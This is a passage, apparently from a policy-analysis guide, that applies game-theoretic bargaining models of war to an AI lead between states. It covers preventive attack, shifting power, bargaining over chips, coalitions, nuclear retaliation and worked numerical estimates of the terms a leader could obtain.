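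One test covers both fast and slow growth. It discounts the leader's expected value for war in each future year, p_t − c_L, back to today. If the result exceeds p + c_R for any year, no payment keeps the peace. If p rises in two yearly steps of 0.2, the figure for the second year is 0.81 × 0.8, or 0.65, which is above the limit of 0.6. If the same total rise takes four years, in steps of 0.1, the highest figure is 0.52 and peace is possible, but the leader would have to accept about 22 per cent of the benefits for those four years. If both states were more patient, with a δ of 0.95, even the four-year rise would bring war. The test should be repeated from each later year, since the rival could also fight then.

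Growth can also cause war by making peace expensive. Powell quotes President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states will reject peace if their combined military spending each year exceeds the yearly damage of a war. In the base example, an AI arms race would therefore be enough to cause war if it cost the two sides together more than 0.2 of the benefits every year, even if neither pulled ahead.

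### When the growth is uncertain or hidden

Nobody knows for certain how fast an AI lead will grow. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study states that acquire a new weapon by chance. A state's odds improve once its rival has the weapon, because it can then copy or steal it. In their model, war is more likely when a shift in power is probable and would be large and lasting. War can also break out before either side has the weapon, if one side is more likely to get it or if both fear a war once one of them does.

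In the base example, suppose the leader's odds have a single chance to rise by 0.3. A rival that keeps its half in the meantime will wait unless it thinks the rise is more than 56 per cent likely. For a rise of 0.4, the threshold is 37 per cent. A government can therefore fight over a shift that would never have happened, or fail to prevent a large one because it seemed remote. Bas and Coe think the second mistake helps explain why the United States did not use force to protect its nuclear monopoly, because Washington expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did.

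Secrecy adds a further difficulty. Bas and Coe describe a model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro in which a state chooses whether to pursue a new weapon, and its opponent has to guess. In an example with the same numbers, the leader can secretly start a project that costs 0.9, nearly a year's benefits, and would raise its odds by 0.3 next year. The leader would always start the project if the rival never attacked, but if it always did, the rival would always attack and the project would be a waste.

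Neither side can therefore act predictably. In equilibrium, the leader starts the project 56 per cent of the time and the rival attacks half the time. In 44 per cent of the wars, there is no project. A leader without a project would benefit from letting inspectors in, but a leader that refused would then look as if it had one.

This problem seems more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe note that the US government knew the Soviet bomb project existed and was unsure only of its progress. A government could run an AI project in data centres that already do commercial work, so a rival might not know the project had started.

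### Bargaining over chips and computing power

The analysis so far assumes that the leader's strength grows regardless of what the two sides agree. But some concessions also change each side's odds of winning. Powell gives the examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where the disputed territory was also a source of military strength. Chips and computing power are similar, because a rival that gives up part of its chip stock is weaker the next year and may then face a larger demand.

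Fearon (1996), whose model Powell describes, found that a rival gives in to the first demand even though it can see where the demands will end, as long as small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly. The leader keeps each demand just small enough that the rival is indifferent between conceding and fighting.

Suppose each state's share of the chips is also its share of the benefits and its chance of winning a war. The states start with half each, δ is 0.9, and the rival would lose the equivalent of one year's total benefits by going to war. The leader gains one percentage point every year and has everything after fifty years, without a war. The rival's share shrinks slowly enough that its total benefits over time equal what it could have got by fighting at the start. The leader's average share is 0.6, the same cap as before.

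This outcome depends on the odds changing smoothly. They may jump if one more concession would leave the rival unable to train an advanced model. A leader that is content with its share would stop short of that point, but one that would rather fight than stop there can make no demand that the rival will accept. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size is enough to cause this breakdown if both states are patient. Powell finds that the outcome is less fragile when war does lasting damage and the state giving ground makes the offers. In that case, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, only a jump of at least 0.25 causes a breakdown. It is uncertain whether computing power creates such jumps, since a country with fewer chips can often run them for longer.

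If strength can change hands, the leader could also give some of it up to calm the rival. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) proves that shifts in power never cause war in a model where two states can bargain over their military resources as well as the disputed good. A leader that expects its odds to rise by 0.3 could leave some data centres unbuilt, or sell the rival enough chips, to hold the rise to 0.2. In the base example, it would then gain 0.09 on average instead of losing 0.10 from the war that the larger rise would cause.

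Chadefaux gives real examples, including the 1987 treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles and France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometres from the German border. The French example also shows the weakness of such gestures, since Germany declared war on France four days later. Chadefaux notes that the remedy can fail if third parties or domestic politics interfere, if one state is more patient than the other, or if power is hard to trade separately from other benefits.

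That last condition is a problem for AI, because chips that strengthen an army also earn money. Bas and Coe are more pessimistic in general, arguing that when a technology would greatly change the balance of power, the transfers needed to offset it would threaten the existence of the state making them.

Chadefaux's argument is stronger for things a rival can count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is poorly suited to traditional arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking compliance would expose economic and military secrets. A deal over newly built chips looks feasible, but one over what existing chips may run would be much harder to verify. An estimate should therefore assume that states will trade power only where someone could verify the trade.

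### Whether a rival would attack to stop an AI lead

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. A government would race because it expected a decisive military advantage, but a rival that shared this expectation and cared above all about survival would have a strong reason to attack first. Powell's condition has the same implication, because the same Δ makes the race attractive to the leader and frightening to the rival.

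In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. Their paper conflicts with Katzke and Futerman's less than it seems to, because Katzke and Futerman assume the advantage would be decisive, while Burdette and Demelash estimate how likely a war is.

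The bargaining model gives some support to their ranking. Suppose the leader's odds have reached 0.8 and will fall by 0.25 because the rival is about to catch up. War is worth 7 to the leader now. Peace is worth at most 6.85, which is the value of getting all of this year's benefits and 0.65 of each later year's, so the leader fights. In the earlier table, a rise of the same size from even odds still allowed peace. The difference is small and depends on the numbers, but it means that an estimate should also account for what the leader would do if its lead were about to end.

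Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to expect no all-out preventive war. If the combined costs of war exceed 1, no shift in the odds can exceed them. A limited strike on data centres is a more realistic danger. In the base example, if such a strike delayed a rise of 0.3 by three years, the rival would keep its half for longer, which is worth 0.49 of a year's total benefits. A 5 per cent risk of escalation to a war in which the rival lost ten years' benefits would cancel the gain. A state might also threaten sabotage to deter a rival's project, although the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that such threats are credible.

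Even a successful strike may only delay the shift in power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that theories of preventive war rarely explain how fighting removes the fear that caused it. By their count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory, so the rising state usually survived and could rise again. They argue that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary for preventive war but not sufficient. Powell's calculation assumes that war ends the shift permanently, so it overstates what a rival could gain by attacking an AI leader that can rebuild.

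Beliefs about AI could still raise the risk of war. When the newsletter Import AI discussed a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, its answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Karl Mueller argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that fear of a disarming attack could lead to preventive action even if such an attack were technically impossible. In the same volume, Fearon thinks a sudden, decisive shift is too unlikely to justify a preemptive attack but accepts that shorter timelines could produce more panicked responses.

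The calculation therefore uses the Δ that the rival expects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), predicts that China will follow American AI projects closely. It adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubts make an early attack less likely, but they could disappear quickly if they are mistaken.

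### Whether the leader could promise restraint

The remaining remedy is for the leader to make a promise the rival can believe. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They find that this would be difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will obtain such power, for two reasons.

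One problem is that the reward for breaking the promise grows with the lead. Suppose the leader's odds will rise by 0.3, and it promises to take no more than 0.61 of the benefits although it could insist on 0.70. That promise would keep the peace if the rival believed it. But breaking it would gain the leader 0.89 of a year's total benefits, so the penalty would have to be at least that large to deter it. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states can retaliate only if they still have the power to do so.

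The other reason is that intentions change. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and the same president may want more once the country is able to get more. A sacrifice made today to show good intentions reveals little about either possibility.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it for conquest. In the base example, a rival that expects to lose everything next year if all three are true will wait as long as it puts their joint probability below 22 per cent. If it thinks each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the joint probability is 34 per cent and it fights. If reassurance lowered only the third probability to 45 per cent, the rival would wait. A promise not to use the advantage for conquest may not have to last for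 ever, since the rival may expect to catch up.

This is a convincing reason to take restraint seriously, but it works best when the danger is already moderate. A rival that is certain about the first two points would fight if it put the chance of conquest at 22 per cent or more.

A leader could strengthen its commitment by making itself unable to take some actions. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and enforce rules on what the chip may do. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

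Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. That check would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored chips 63 per cent of the time, so they combine it with other measures, including supervised factories and national intelligence agencies looking for cheating. They believe a basic system could grow fairly quickly but a very high level of assurance would take longer. A leader that expects a sudden jump in its odds would need the system in place, and trusted by its rival, before the jump.

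## Adding a third power and coalitions against the leader

A leader that could beat its rival one-on-one may not be able to beat the rival and its allies. If a third state would join the rival, the leader's bargaining leverage depends on its odds of beating both. A third state can also help the leader, or agree to stay neutral for whichever side offers it more.

### The odds against two states at once

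The ratio form extends easily to three states that each fight for themselves:

p = M_L^m / (M_L^m + M_2^m + M_3^m)

If two of them fight as a coalition, the simplest assumption is that their capabilities add up before the exponent applies:

p = M_L^m / (M_L^m + (M_2 + M_3)^m)

Suppose the leader has a capability of 60, the rival 25 and a third power 15. The other values are the same as in the base example, and the rival makes the offers.

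| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's odds against the rival alone | Against both | Leader's gain if the third power stays out | If it joins the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

When m is 1, the coalition brings the leader back to the 0.6 threshold and removes its leverage, but when m is 4, the leader keeps nearly two thirds of its gain.

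The third power's decision is often uncertain. If m is 2 and both governments think there is an even chance that it will join the rival, the leader's odds average 0.77 and its gain is 0.17. If m is 1, the leader keeps some leverage unless the third power is certain to join the rival.

The decision matters most when the stronger side always wins. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014), an attacker wins if its strength exceeds the defenders' combined strength multiplied by a factor for the advantage of defence. If that factor is 2, a leader with strength 60 beats a rival with strength 25, because 60 is more than 50, but loses to the pair with combined strength 40, because 60 is less than 80.

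### Why capabilities do not simply add

All allies benefit from a win, however little each contributes, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Boudreau and Sanders, in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*, describe how severe this problem can be. In their standard model, three equal states each choose how much to spend on a fight for a prize worth 1. If they fight separately, each spends 2/9 and has a one-in-three chance of winning.

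If two of them ally and agree to split the prize evenly, each can gain only half of it. Together they therefore spend half as much as the outsider, whose chance of winning rises to two in three. The outsider is much better off facing the alliance than facing the two states separately.

Boudreau and Sanders show that the problem disappears if allies divide the prize in proportion to what they contributed and lower each other's costs. They find some support in studies of NATO. When the alliance relied mainly on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member whether it paid or not, richer members spent a larger share of their income on defence. That pattern vanished after 1967, when NATO adopted a strategy that needed different forces from different members, and returned in the 2000s.

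*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to measure all this, and it models bargaining and fighting together. In an early version, *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2016), one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. If there is a war, every state on each side decides how much effort to make. A state's contribution is its effort multiplied by its military effectiveness, and a side's chance of winning is its share of all the contributions.

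Kenkel and Ramsay then estimated the values of effectiveness, effort costs and uncertainty that best explained which disputes became wars and who won. The early version used 2,295 disputes between 1816 and 2001, with 5,451 participants. Disputes that ended without war also provide evidence, because the estimates must be consistent with the two sides having settled.

In the 2025 article, population and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness, while the type of government and geopolitical considerations matter less. In the early version, economic and political characteristics had no discernible effect, so the estimates seem sensitive to how the model is set up. The article's broader conclusion, that a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power, is more reliable because it follows from the incentives.

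The fitted model can also estimate what would have happened if different states had fought. Kenkel and Ramsay use it to ask whether the two World Wars would have gone very differently if the United States had entered sooner. According to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, the simulations suggest that earlier entry could plausibly have changed the outcomes even though America's allies would have made less effort in response, so a very effective ally can be worth having despite that loss of effort.

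In the example with capabilities of 60, 25 and 15, suppose the third power joins the rival but contributes only 40 per cent of its capability. The coalition's capability is then 31 instead of 40. With m at 1, the leader's chance of winning is 0.66, and it regains leverage of 0.06.

Practical problems further reduce a coalition's combined strength. An article in Military Strategy Magazine lists disagreements over aims, incompatible weapons and communications, and the difficulty of supplying a combined force. Governments also dislike giving up control of their troops. Morey (2018) describes how the Allies in the First World War put their armies under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, whose unified plan helped end the war.

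But a coalition can be stronger than the sum of its members' capabilities, for example when one ally provides bases that another's aircraft need. Wolford (2015), in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, finds that this is very often the case and that coalitions are only sometimes weaker than the sum. An analyst without detailed knowledge of the forces could start from the simple sum and then try values a quarter higher and lower. In the example, with m at 1, this gives the leader a 0.55 to 0.67 chance of winning.

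### Whether a weaker state opposes the leader, stands aside or joins it

Political scientists call it balancing when a state sides against the strongest power, and bandwagoning when it sides with it. A state can also stay out, which often brings the smallest losses. Suppose m is 2 and the third power would lose 0.1 by fighting, on a scale where the disputed good is worth 1. Joining the rival lowers the leader's chance of winning by 0.16, so it is worthwhile only if the third power values stopping the leader at 0.63 or more. A state that expects to be the leader's next target might value it that highly, but a distant trading partner probably would not.

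In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) finds that two of three armed contestants will join forces only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that their combined forces are more likely to win than the same forces fighting separately. In the ratio form, this requires m > 1. When an alliance forms, it tends to be between the two weaker contestants against the strongest.

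In the example, suppose m is 2 and any two allies who win then fight each other for the prize. If all three states fight separately, the rival wins with probability 0.14 and the third power with probability 0.05. If these two ally, their chances of winning the prize rise to 0.23 and 0.08. Either would gain almost nothing by joining the leader instead, because the leader would probably win the second fight.

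With m at 1, the rival's chance is 0.25 and the third power's is 0.15 however the three align. So the rival and the third power have no military reason to form the coalition that would completely remove the leader's leverage. However, Skaperdas compares the coalition with a free-for-all. Opponents have a better reason to unite if the leader can attack them one at a time.

Garfinkel (2004) argues that free riding may make an alliance attractive even without increasing returns. This is presumably because members who rely on each other waste less on arms.

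Distrust between the weaker states hinders a coalition against the leader less than one might expect. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, by Niou and Zeigler, models states that divide their resources between arms and production. The winners share what the losers have not spent on arms, and two allies turn on each other with a known probability. A state that fears its ally arms more heavily, and those arms also count against the common enemy.

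Suppose the strongest state has 40 per cent of all resources and two weaker ones have 30 per cent each. If the weaker two trust each other completely, the formulas give the strongest state a 0.53 chance of winning. If there is an even chance that the alliance collapses, the strongest state's chance falls to 0.43. The strongest state should therefore not assume that quarrelling opponents will fight less well, although their alliance is more likely to collapse.

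Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends and balance with enemies. In one example, a weak state prefers the other weak state as an ally, even though it has an even chance of falling out with that state and only a one-in-four chance of falling out with the strongest. A large ally is dangerous because it can leave its smaller partner to do most of the arming.

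They also give a case in which the weak state joins the strongest, with a 95 per cent chance of falling out with the other weak state and a 5 per cent chance with the strongest. Their payoff formula does not quite support this choice, since it values siding with the other weak state at 0.113 and joining the strongest at 0.111. With the other numbers unchanged, joining the strongest state is the better choice only if the risk of falling out with it is below about 2 per cent.

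The historical evidence points more towards bandwagoning. Ruggiero (2023), in *What Makes a World War?*, fits a model of who starts and joins wars to 2,436 disputes between 1816 and 2014. As power becomes more unequal, countries on the stronger side become more willing to fight, which makes wars larger. He adds that states may be willing to balance against an attacker, but potential attackers foresee this and avoid starting wars that would lead them to do so.

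Ruggiero assigns each country that stayed out of a war to a side, based on its alliances and rivalries, and then estimates how willing it was to fight on that side. His "bandwagoning" finding is therefore that a state is more willing to fight for the side it already favours if that side is strong. It does not show that a neutral state will join an AI leader because the leader is ahead.

Capabilities alone also predict alignment poorly. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, examines states in Southwest Asia and criticises both the balancing and the bandwagoning hypotheses for considering only the distribution of power. Ruggiero finds that economic ties have consistently made third countries less willing to join wars, and that this made attackers bolder before the end of the Cold War. When he applies his model to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, removing all trade slightly raises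 the chance of war and its expected size.

### Deals that hold between two states but not among three

As long as war is costly, two states always have some division that both prefer to fighting, but three states may have none. Suppose three equal states each hold a third of a good and m is 2, so that any two of them would beat the third with probability 0.8. If a war would cost the two attackers 0.1 between them, it is worth 0.7 to them, which is more than the two thirds they hold. No other division would help, because some pair always holds two thirds or less.

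Higher war costs restore peace among three equal states once they reach 0.13 for each attacking pair. With capabilities of 60, 25 and 15, the figure is 0.06, so the base costs of 0.1 for each state are enough. In this respect, peace is more fragile among three equal powers than when one state is well ahead. The calculation assumes that the two attackers could trust each other to share what they took. Often they can't, which makes such attacks rarer.

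Even if an acceptable deal exists, finding it takes longer when more governments have to agree. Chiba and Johnson (2019) argue that coalitions prolong crises by complicating bargaining, and their analysis of 255 crises since the Second World War supports this. For an AI leader, delay can matter as much as the terms of the deal. If its lead will last only a year, a coalition might not agree on a joint demand before the lead ends.

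### Which states count in a dispute over AI

A third state can change the terms without an advanced AI model of its own if it noticeably changes the leader's odds of winning or the leader's costs. The powers to consider may therefore include more than the United States and China, which would probably be the only two if only the most advanced models mattered. In the example with m at 2, a state with a capability of 5 would lower the leader's odds by only 0.05, far less than the likely error in those odds. Three such states acting together would lower the odds by 0.16.

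A weak third power can remove the leader's leverage if it has nuclear weapons. Take the leader whose threat is credible only while the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 4.9 per cent, and suppose its AI has cut the rival's chance of retaliating to 3 per cent. If the third power would also retaliate, with the same 3 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 5.9 per cent, and the leader's threat is no longer credible. A capability score of 15 would therefore badly understate how much such a state, for example Russia, could help China.

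A state can also raise the leader's costs without fighting. If third countries would respond to a war with sanctions that raised the leader's costs from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Legitimacy can lower those costs. If allied governments' approval of the leader's demand halved the leader's political and economic costs, the threshold would fall to 0.55. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay add that an ally's resources make a threatened state more willing to fight back, which may deter the challenger from starting a crisis.

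How much an ally adds depends on how much AI improves military capability. In the earlier illustration, doubling the quality of a country's AI made its forces 19 per cent more capable. On that assumption, an ally whose data centres made the leader's AI 20 per cent better would add less than 5 per cent to the leader's military strength, while one that added 20 per cent to the leader's ships and aircraft would add the full 20 per cent. An ally's territory can be even more valuable in a war far from the leader's home, because the leader may be unable to use much of its force without nearby bases.

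Chips give a third power leverage mainly because it can withhold them. Taiwan makes advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce them, so either could slow one side's progress in AI without sending troops. But a cut-off has little effect on the chips a country already has. It changes the odds of winning a war over years, so an estimate should include it in the expected growth of the lead, not in today's odds.

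States can share technology without forming an alliance. In *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (2026), allies have a better chance of winning but must share the prize, whereas technological partners only make it easier for each other to exert effort. A leader that sells computing power to a friendly state may strengthen it without owing it a share of any settlement, but the leader can't count on its help.

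### What a coalition costs the leader

A coalition behind the leader, such as the coalition of democracies that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, increases the chance of winning but also the number of governments with a claim on the gains. Suppose m is 2 and the third power joins the leader. Their chance of winning is 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the leader alone, so their side can claim an extra 0.05. If the third power wants more than that in return, the leader is worse off than if the third power had stayed neutral.

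Keeping the third power from siding with the rival is worth much more to the leader than gaining its active help. If the third power would otherwise oppose the leader, its neutrality raises the leader's share by 0.16. With m at 1, neutrality still adds 0.11, while active help adds only 0.04. A leader that is already well ahead therefore seems to gain more from offering concessions, such as chip licences, to keep potential opponents neutral than from using them to recruit partners.

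The rival can also bid for the third power's help. The rival keeps whatever the leader loses, so that help is worth 0.16 to the rival too. A state that could credibly take either side might therefore gain more from the AI lead than the leader does, since the leader has only 0.09 left after giving away 0.16.

The leader's partners may also do less as it becomes stronger. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and its partners defending the status quo against a challenger that does not know how costly each of them would find a war. When the great power expects to do better in a war, the coalition deters more effectively but the partners free ride more. Adding partners can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how far the great power dominates the coalition. Because the model is about defending the status quo, it applies more directly to a leader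 protecting existing terms than to one demanding new ones.

Experiments suggest that the states most eager to join a coalition may be the least useful to it. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015), weakly motivated players had an incentive to join an alliance and free ride on strongly motivated players, who preferred to stand alone. These were people in a laboratory, but the same could happen in a coalition where one member has much better AI than the rest.

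Partners may also fear the leader. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models American pressure on Denmark over Greenland and finds that NATO can restrain its strongest member only if enough other members are willing to enforce its rules. If too few are willing, defection spreads. The paper tested its predictions in 3,604 games played by AI models, which is weak evidence about governments. Still, if the leader used its AI advantage to force concessions from an ally, other allies would have reason to expect the same treatment, and an estimate of the leader's leverage that counts on their help would be too high.

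### Choosing the coalition to use in an estimate

1. List every state that could noticeably change the leader's odds or costs. Include states that would never send troops but could refuse bases, impose sanctions, cut off chips or threaten nuclear retaliation.
2. For each plausible line-up, reduce or increase the members' combined capability to allow for free riding and for how well their forces fit together. Then recalculate p and c_L.
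3. Check that each member would still want to take part once a war began. Multiply the change it would make to the odds by the value it places on the result, and compare this with its cost of fighting. In the example with m at 2, a third power that values stopping the leader at 0.8 gains 0.13 by joining at a cost of 0.1, so its threat is credible. If it values that at 0.5, it stays out.
4. Check whether either side could buy a member off. A third power that gains only 0.03 from joining would stay neutral for a slightly larger payment, unless the rival offered it more.
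5. Base the terms on the line-up that is worst for the leader among those that pass both checks, since that is the war the rival can credibly threaten. If the rival is unsure that its partner would come, average the odds with and without it.
6. Subtract whatever the leader pays to partners and neutral states. A leader that gains 0.25 because it has paid a third power 0.10 to stay out has leverage of 0.25 over the rival but is only 0.15 better off.

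## Working an estimate from lead to terms

Three hypothetical disputes, with assumed numbers, show how the steps fit together. In each dispute, the leader holds half of the good (q = 0.5), that division can continue if talks fail, and the two states would have even odds of winning a war without AI. The examples first assume that no third state takes part, both governments know all the numbers, and neither expects them to change.

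| | Small lead | Large lead | Large lead over a nuclear rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of military capability | 1.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Decisiveness (m) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| War costs for each side, before retaliation | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance that retaliation reaches the leader | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Loss from retaliation, as a multiple of the stakes | – | – | 10 |
| War odds (p) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leader's value for war | 0.47 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
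| Leader's share if the rival makes the offers | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Leader's share if it makes a final demand | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The ratios compare whole military forces, not AI alone. Under the assumptions of the earlier conversion (AI capability doubles every four months, other forces are equal, and b is 0.25), a ratio of 1.3 requires a lead of about six months, and a ratio of 3 requires about 25 months. If b were 0.5, meaning that forces respond more strongly to AI, a lead of 13 months would be enough for a ratio of 3.

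### A small lead

The leader would probably win a war, but war is worth 0.47 to it and it already holds 0.50, so its threat to fight is a bluff and the lead gives it no bargaining leverage.

This estimate of zero is not very secure. With the minimum error band of 0.15 on either side, the leader's odds could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72. At the top of the band, a rival making the offers would concede 0.12. Decisiveness matters just as much, since the concession would be 0.03 if m were 2 and 0.14 if it were 4.

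The estimate of zero also assumes that the existing division can last. If the states would fight unless they settled, the leader's share would be 0.57. If the leader could seize what it wanted, it could take 0.67, but it could already have taken 0.60 with even odds of winning. In both cases, the AI lead adds about 0.07 to the leader's share.

### A large lead

With a 0.90 chance of winning a war, the leader can credibly demand at least 0.75 of the good. The rival would give up the whole good to avoid war, which is worth slightly less than nothing to it. The terms therefore lie between 0.75 and 1. The rival concedes 0.25 if it can make counteroffers and 0.50 if the leader can make a truly final demand. If failure to agree meant war and the states evenly split the savings from avoiding it, the leader would hold 0.90.

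The error band matters less here because the leader's threat would still be credible if its odds were only 0.75. A rival making the offers would concede 0.10 at those odds and 0.35 at odds of 1.

The leader's attitude toward risk makes a bigger difference. If value rises with the square root of the share, as in the earlier example of a risk-averse leader, a war worth 0.75 is as good to the leader as a certain share of 0.56, so the rival concedes only 0.06.

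### A large lead over a nuclear rival

Retaliation adds 0.2 × 10, or 2, to the leader's expected costs, bringing them to 2.15. War is then worth −1.25 to the leader, and even certain victory would raise that only to −1.15. Its threat to fight is therefore not credible, and the terms do not change.

The leader's threat becomes credible only if the chance of retaliation falls below 2.5 per cent. If each generation of its AI halved that chance, three generations would lower it to exactly 2.5 per cent, and the threat would still not be credible. A fourth would force the rival to concede about 0.13, if the rival makes the offers.

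The stakes could also be larger. If they were six times as large, the leader's losses from the same war would equal 0.36 of the stakes, which is low enough to make its threat credible, though retaliation would probably be more likely too.

This result applies only to a threat of all-out war, not to a threat of a limited operation.

### What would reverse each result

The next table changes one number at a time. The reversal points are the same whether the rival makes the offers or the leader makes a final demand, because in both cases they depend on whether the leader would rather fight than keep its half.

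| Number changed | Small lead gains leverage if it | Large lead loses leverage if it | Large lead over a nuclear rival gains leverage if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ratio | rises from 1.3 to above 1.5 | falls from 3 to 1.36 | No ratio is high enough |
| Decisiveness (m) | rises from 1 to above 1.55 | falls from 2 to 0.56 | No value is high enough |
| Leader's war costs, before retaliation | fall from 0.1 to below 0.065 | rise from 0.15 to 0.40 | No reduction is large enough |
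| Chance of retaliation, with a loss of 10 | Already zero | rises from 0 to 2.5% | falls from 20% to below 2.5% |
| Loss if retaliation arrives | Does not apply | Does not apply | falls from 10 to below 1.25 |

For the small lead, the capability ratio needs the smallest proportional change, a rise of about 15 per cent. Under the earlier conversion, that means extending the lead from six months to a little over nine. Decisiveness (m) has to rise by 55 per cent, but an error of that size may be more likely, since any value of m from 1 to 4 is plausible for a modern war. An analyst should compare each change with the uncertainty in that input, as well as with the other changes in the table.

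Small errors in several numbers can also combine. Neither a ratio of 1.4 nor an m of 1.25 alone is enough to give the small lead any leverage, but together they raise the chance of winning to just above 0.6.

With the large lead, the leader's threat would remain credible even if decisiveness were 0.70, the estimate from seventeenth-century battles, though the leader would gain only 0.03. A defensive advantage is a more serious problem than low decisiveness, because the leverage would disappear if the leader had to attack and its rival's forces were 2.2 times as effective in defence.

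A small risk of nuclear retaliation would also remove the leader's gain. If the true chance of retaliation were 3 per cent and an analyst assumed it was zero, the analyst would report a gain of 0.25 when the leader gets nothing. It is worth checking whether the rival has a nuclear-armed ally or a few hidden weapons before spending time on the capability ratio.

### Adding doubt, growth and a third power to the large lead

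Each row below adds one factor to the case of a large lead without nuclear weapons. The rival makes the offers in every row, so the baseline is a share of 0.75.

| Addition | Leader's share | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The rival thinks the leader's odds are between 0.7 and 1 | 0.85 | Up |
| The rival thinks they are between 0.5 and 1 | The rival offers 0.65 and the leader fights | From settlement to war |
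| The odds will rise to 1 next year | 0.50 this year, then 0.85 | Down now, up later |
| The odds will fall to 0.5 next year | The leader fights now | From settlement to war |
| A third power as strong as the rival joins it | 0.54 | Down |
| The same third power joins the leader | 0.79, before any payment to it | Slightly up |

In the two rows about doubt, the rival considers every value in its range equally likely. With the narrower range, the rival does best to offer 0.85, enough to satisfy even a leader that is certain to win. A leader whose odds are really 0.90 therefore gains an extra 0.10. With the wider range, satisfying the strongest possible leader would mean conceding too much, so the rival offers 0.65 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war. The leader with odds of 0.90 attacks because war is worth 0.75 to it, more than the offer.

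*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) finds a similar turning point in a model of how two sides divide resources. Once the side proposing the division accepts some risk of war, greater uncertainty about military strength makes war more likely, and a simulation shows the rise can be steep. The proposing side does worse as uncertainty grows, so it has a reason to help reduce that uncertainty. The paper suggests that militarily weak countries with little negotiating power may prefer to increase uncertainty, for example by hiding the progress of their nuclear programmes.

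An analyst can estimate a 40 per cent chance that a dispute will end in war but can't say whether it will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that explaining an individual war comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. On that view, a single war or peaceful settlement is weak evidence of whether the estimate was sound.

The rows about changing odds assume that both states value next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's and that war lowers each state's payoff by 0.15 in every later year. If the leader's odds are about to reach 1, its average gain over all years rises from 0.25 to about 0.32, but its gain this year falls to zero.

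If the rival is about to catch up, the leader has a reason to attack. War now is worth an average of 0.75 a year to the leader. Peace would average only 0.69, even if the rival handed over everything this year and then made the largest concessions it would accept. A deal could prevent war only if the leader's chance of winning were still about 0.57 or higher next year.

The rival might avoid this by catching up more slowly or making its rise less threatening. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which models trade wars, a rising power may keep a costly trade barrier because it helps deter an attack by the declining power. It is much less certain that a government would hold back its own AI for the same reason, since it would give up military strength as well as income.

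The leader also has to see the danger before it will act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that fear of AI is unlikely to lead to preventive war, because policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the threat as science fiction. It adds that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop activity that looks harmless.

If a third power as strong as the rival joined it, the leader's gain would fall from 0.25 to 0.04. Two powers that the leader could easily beat one at a time can therefore hold it almost to the status quo together. The leader would still gain 0.13 if the third power contributed only 60 per cent of its strength, but would gain nothing if the third power were 20 per cent stronger than the rival and contributed fully. Powell considered the restriction to two states the most significant limitation of his 1996 model,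 and these results suggest that he was right to worry.

### Common errors and how to recognise them

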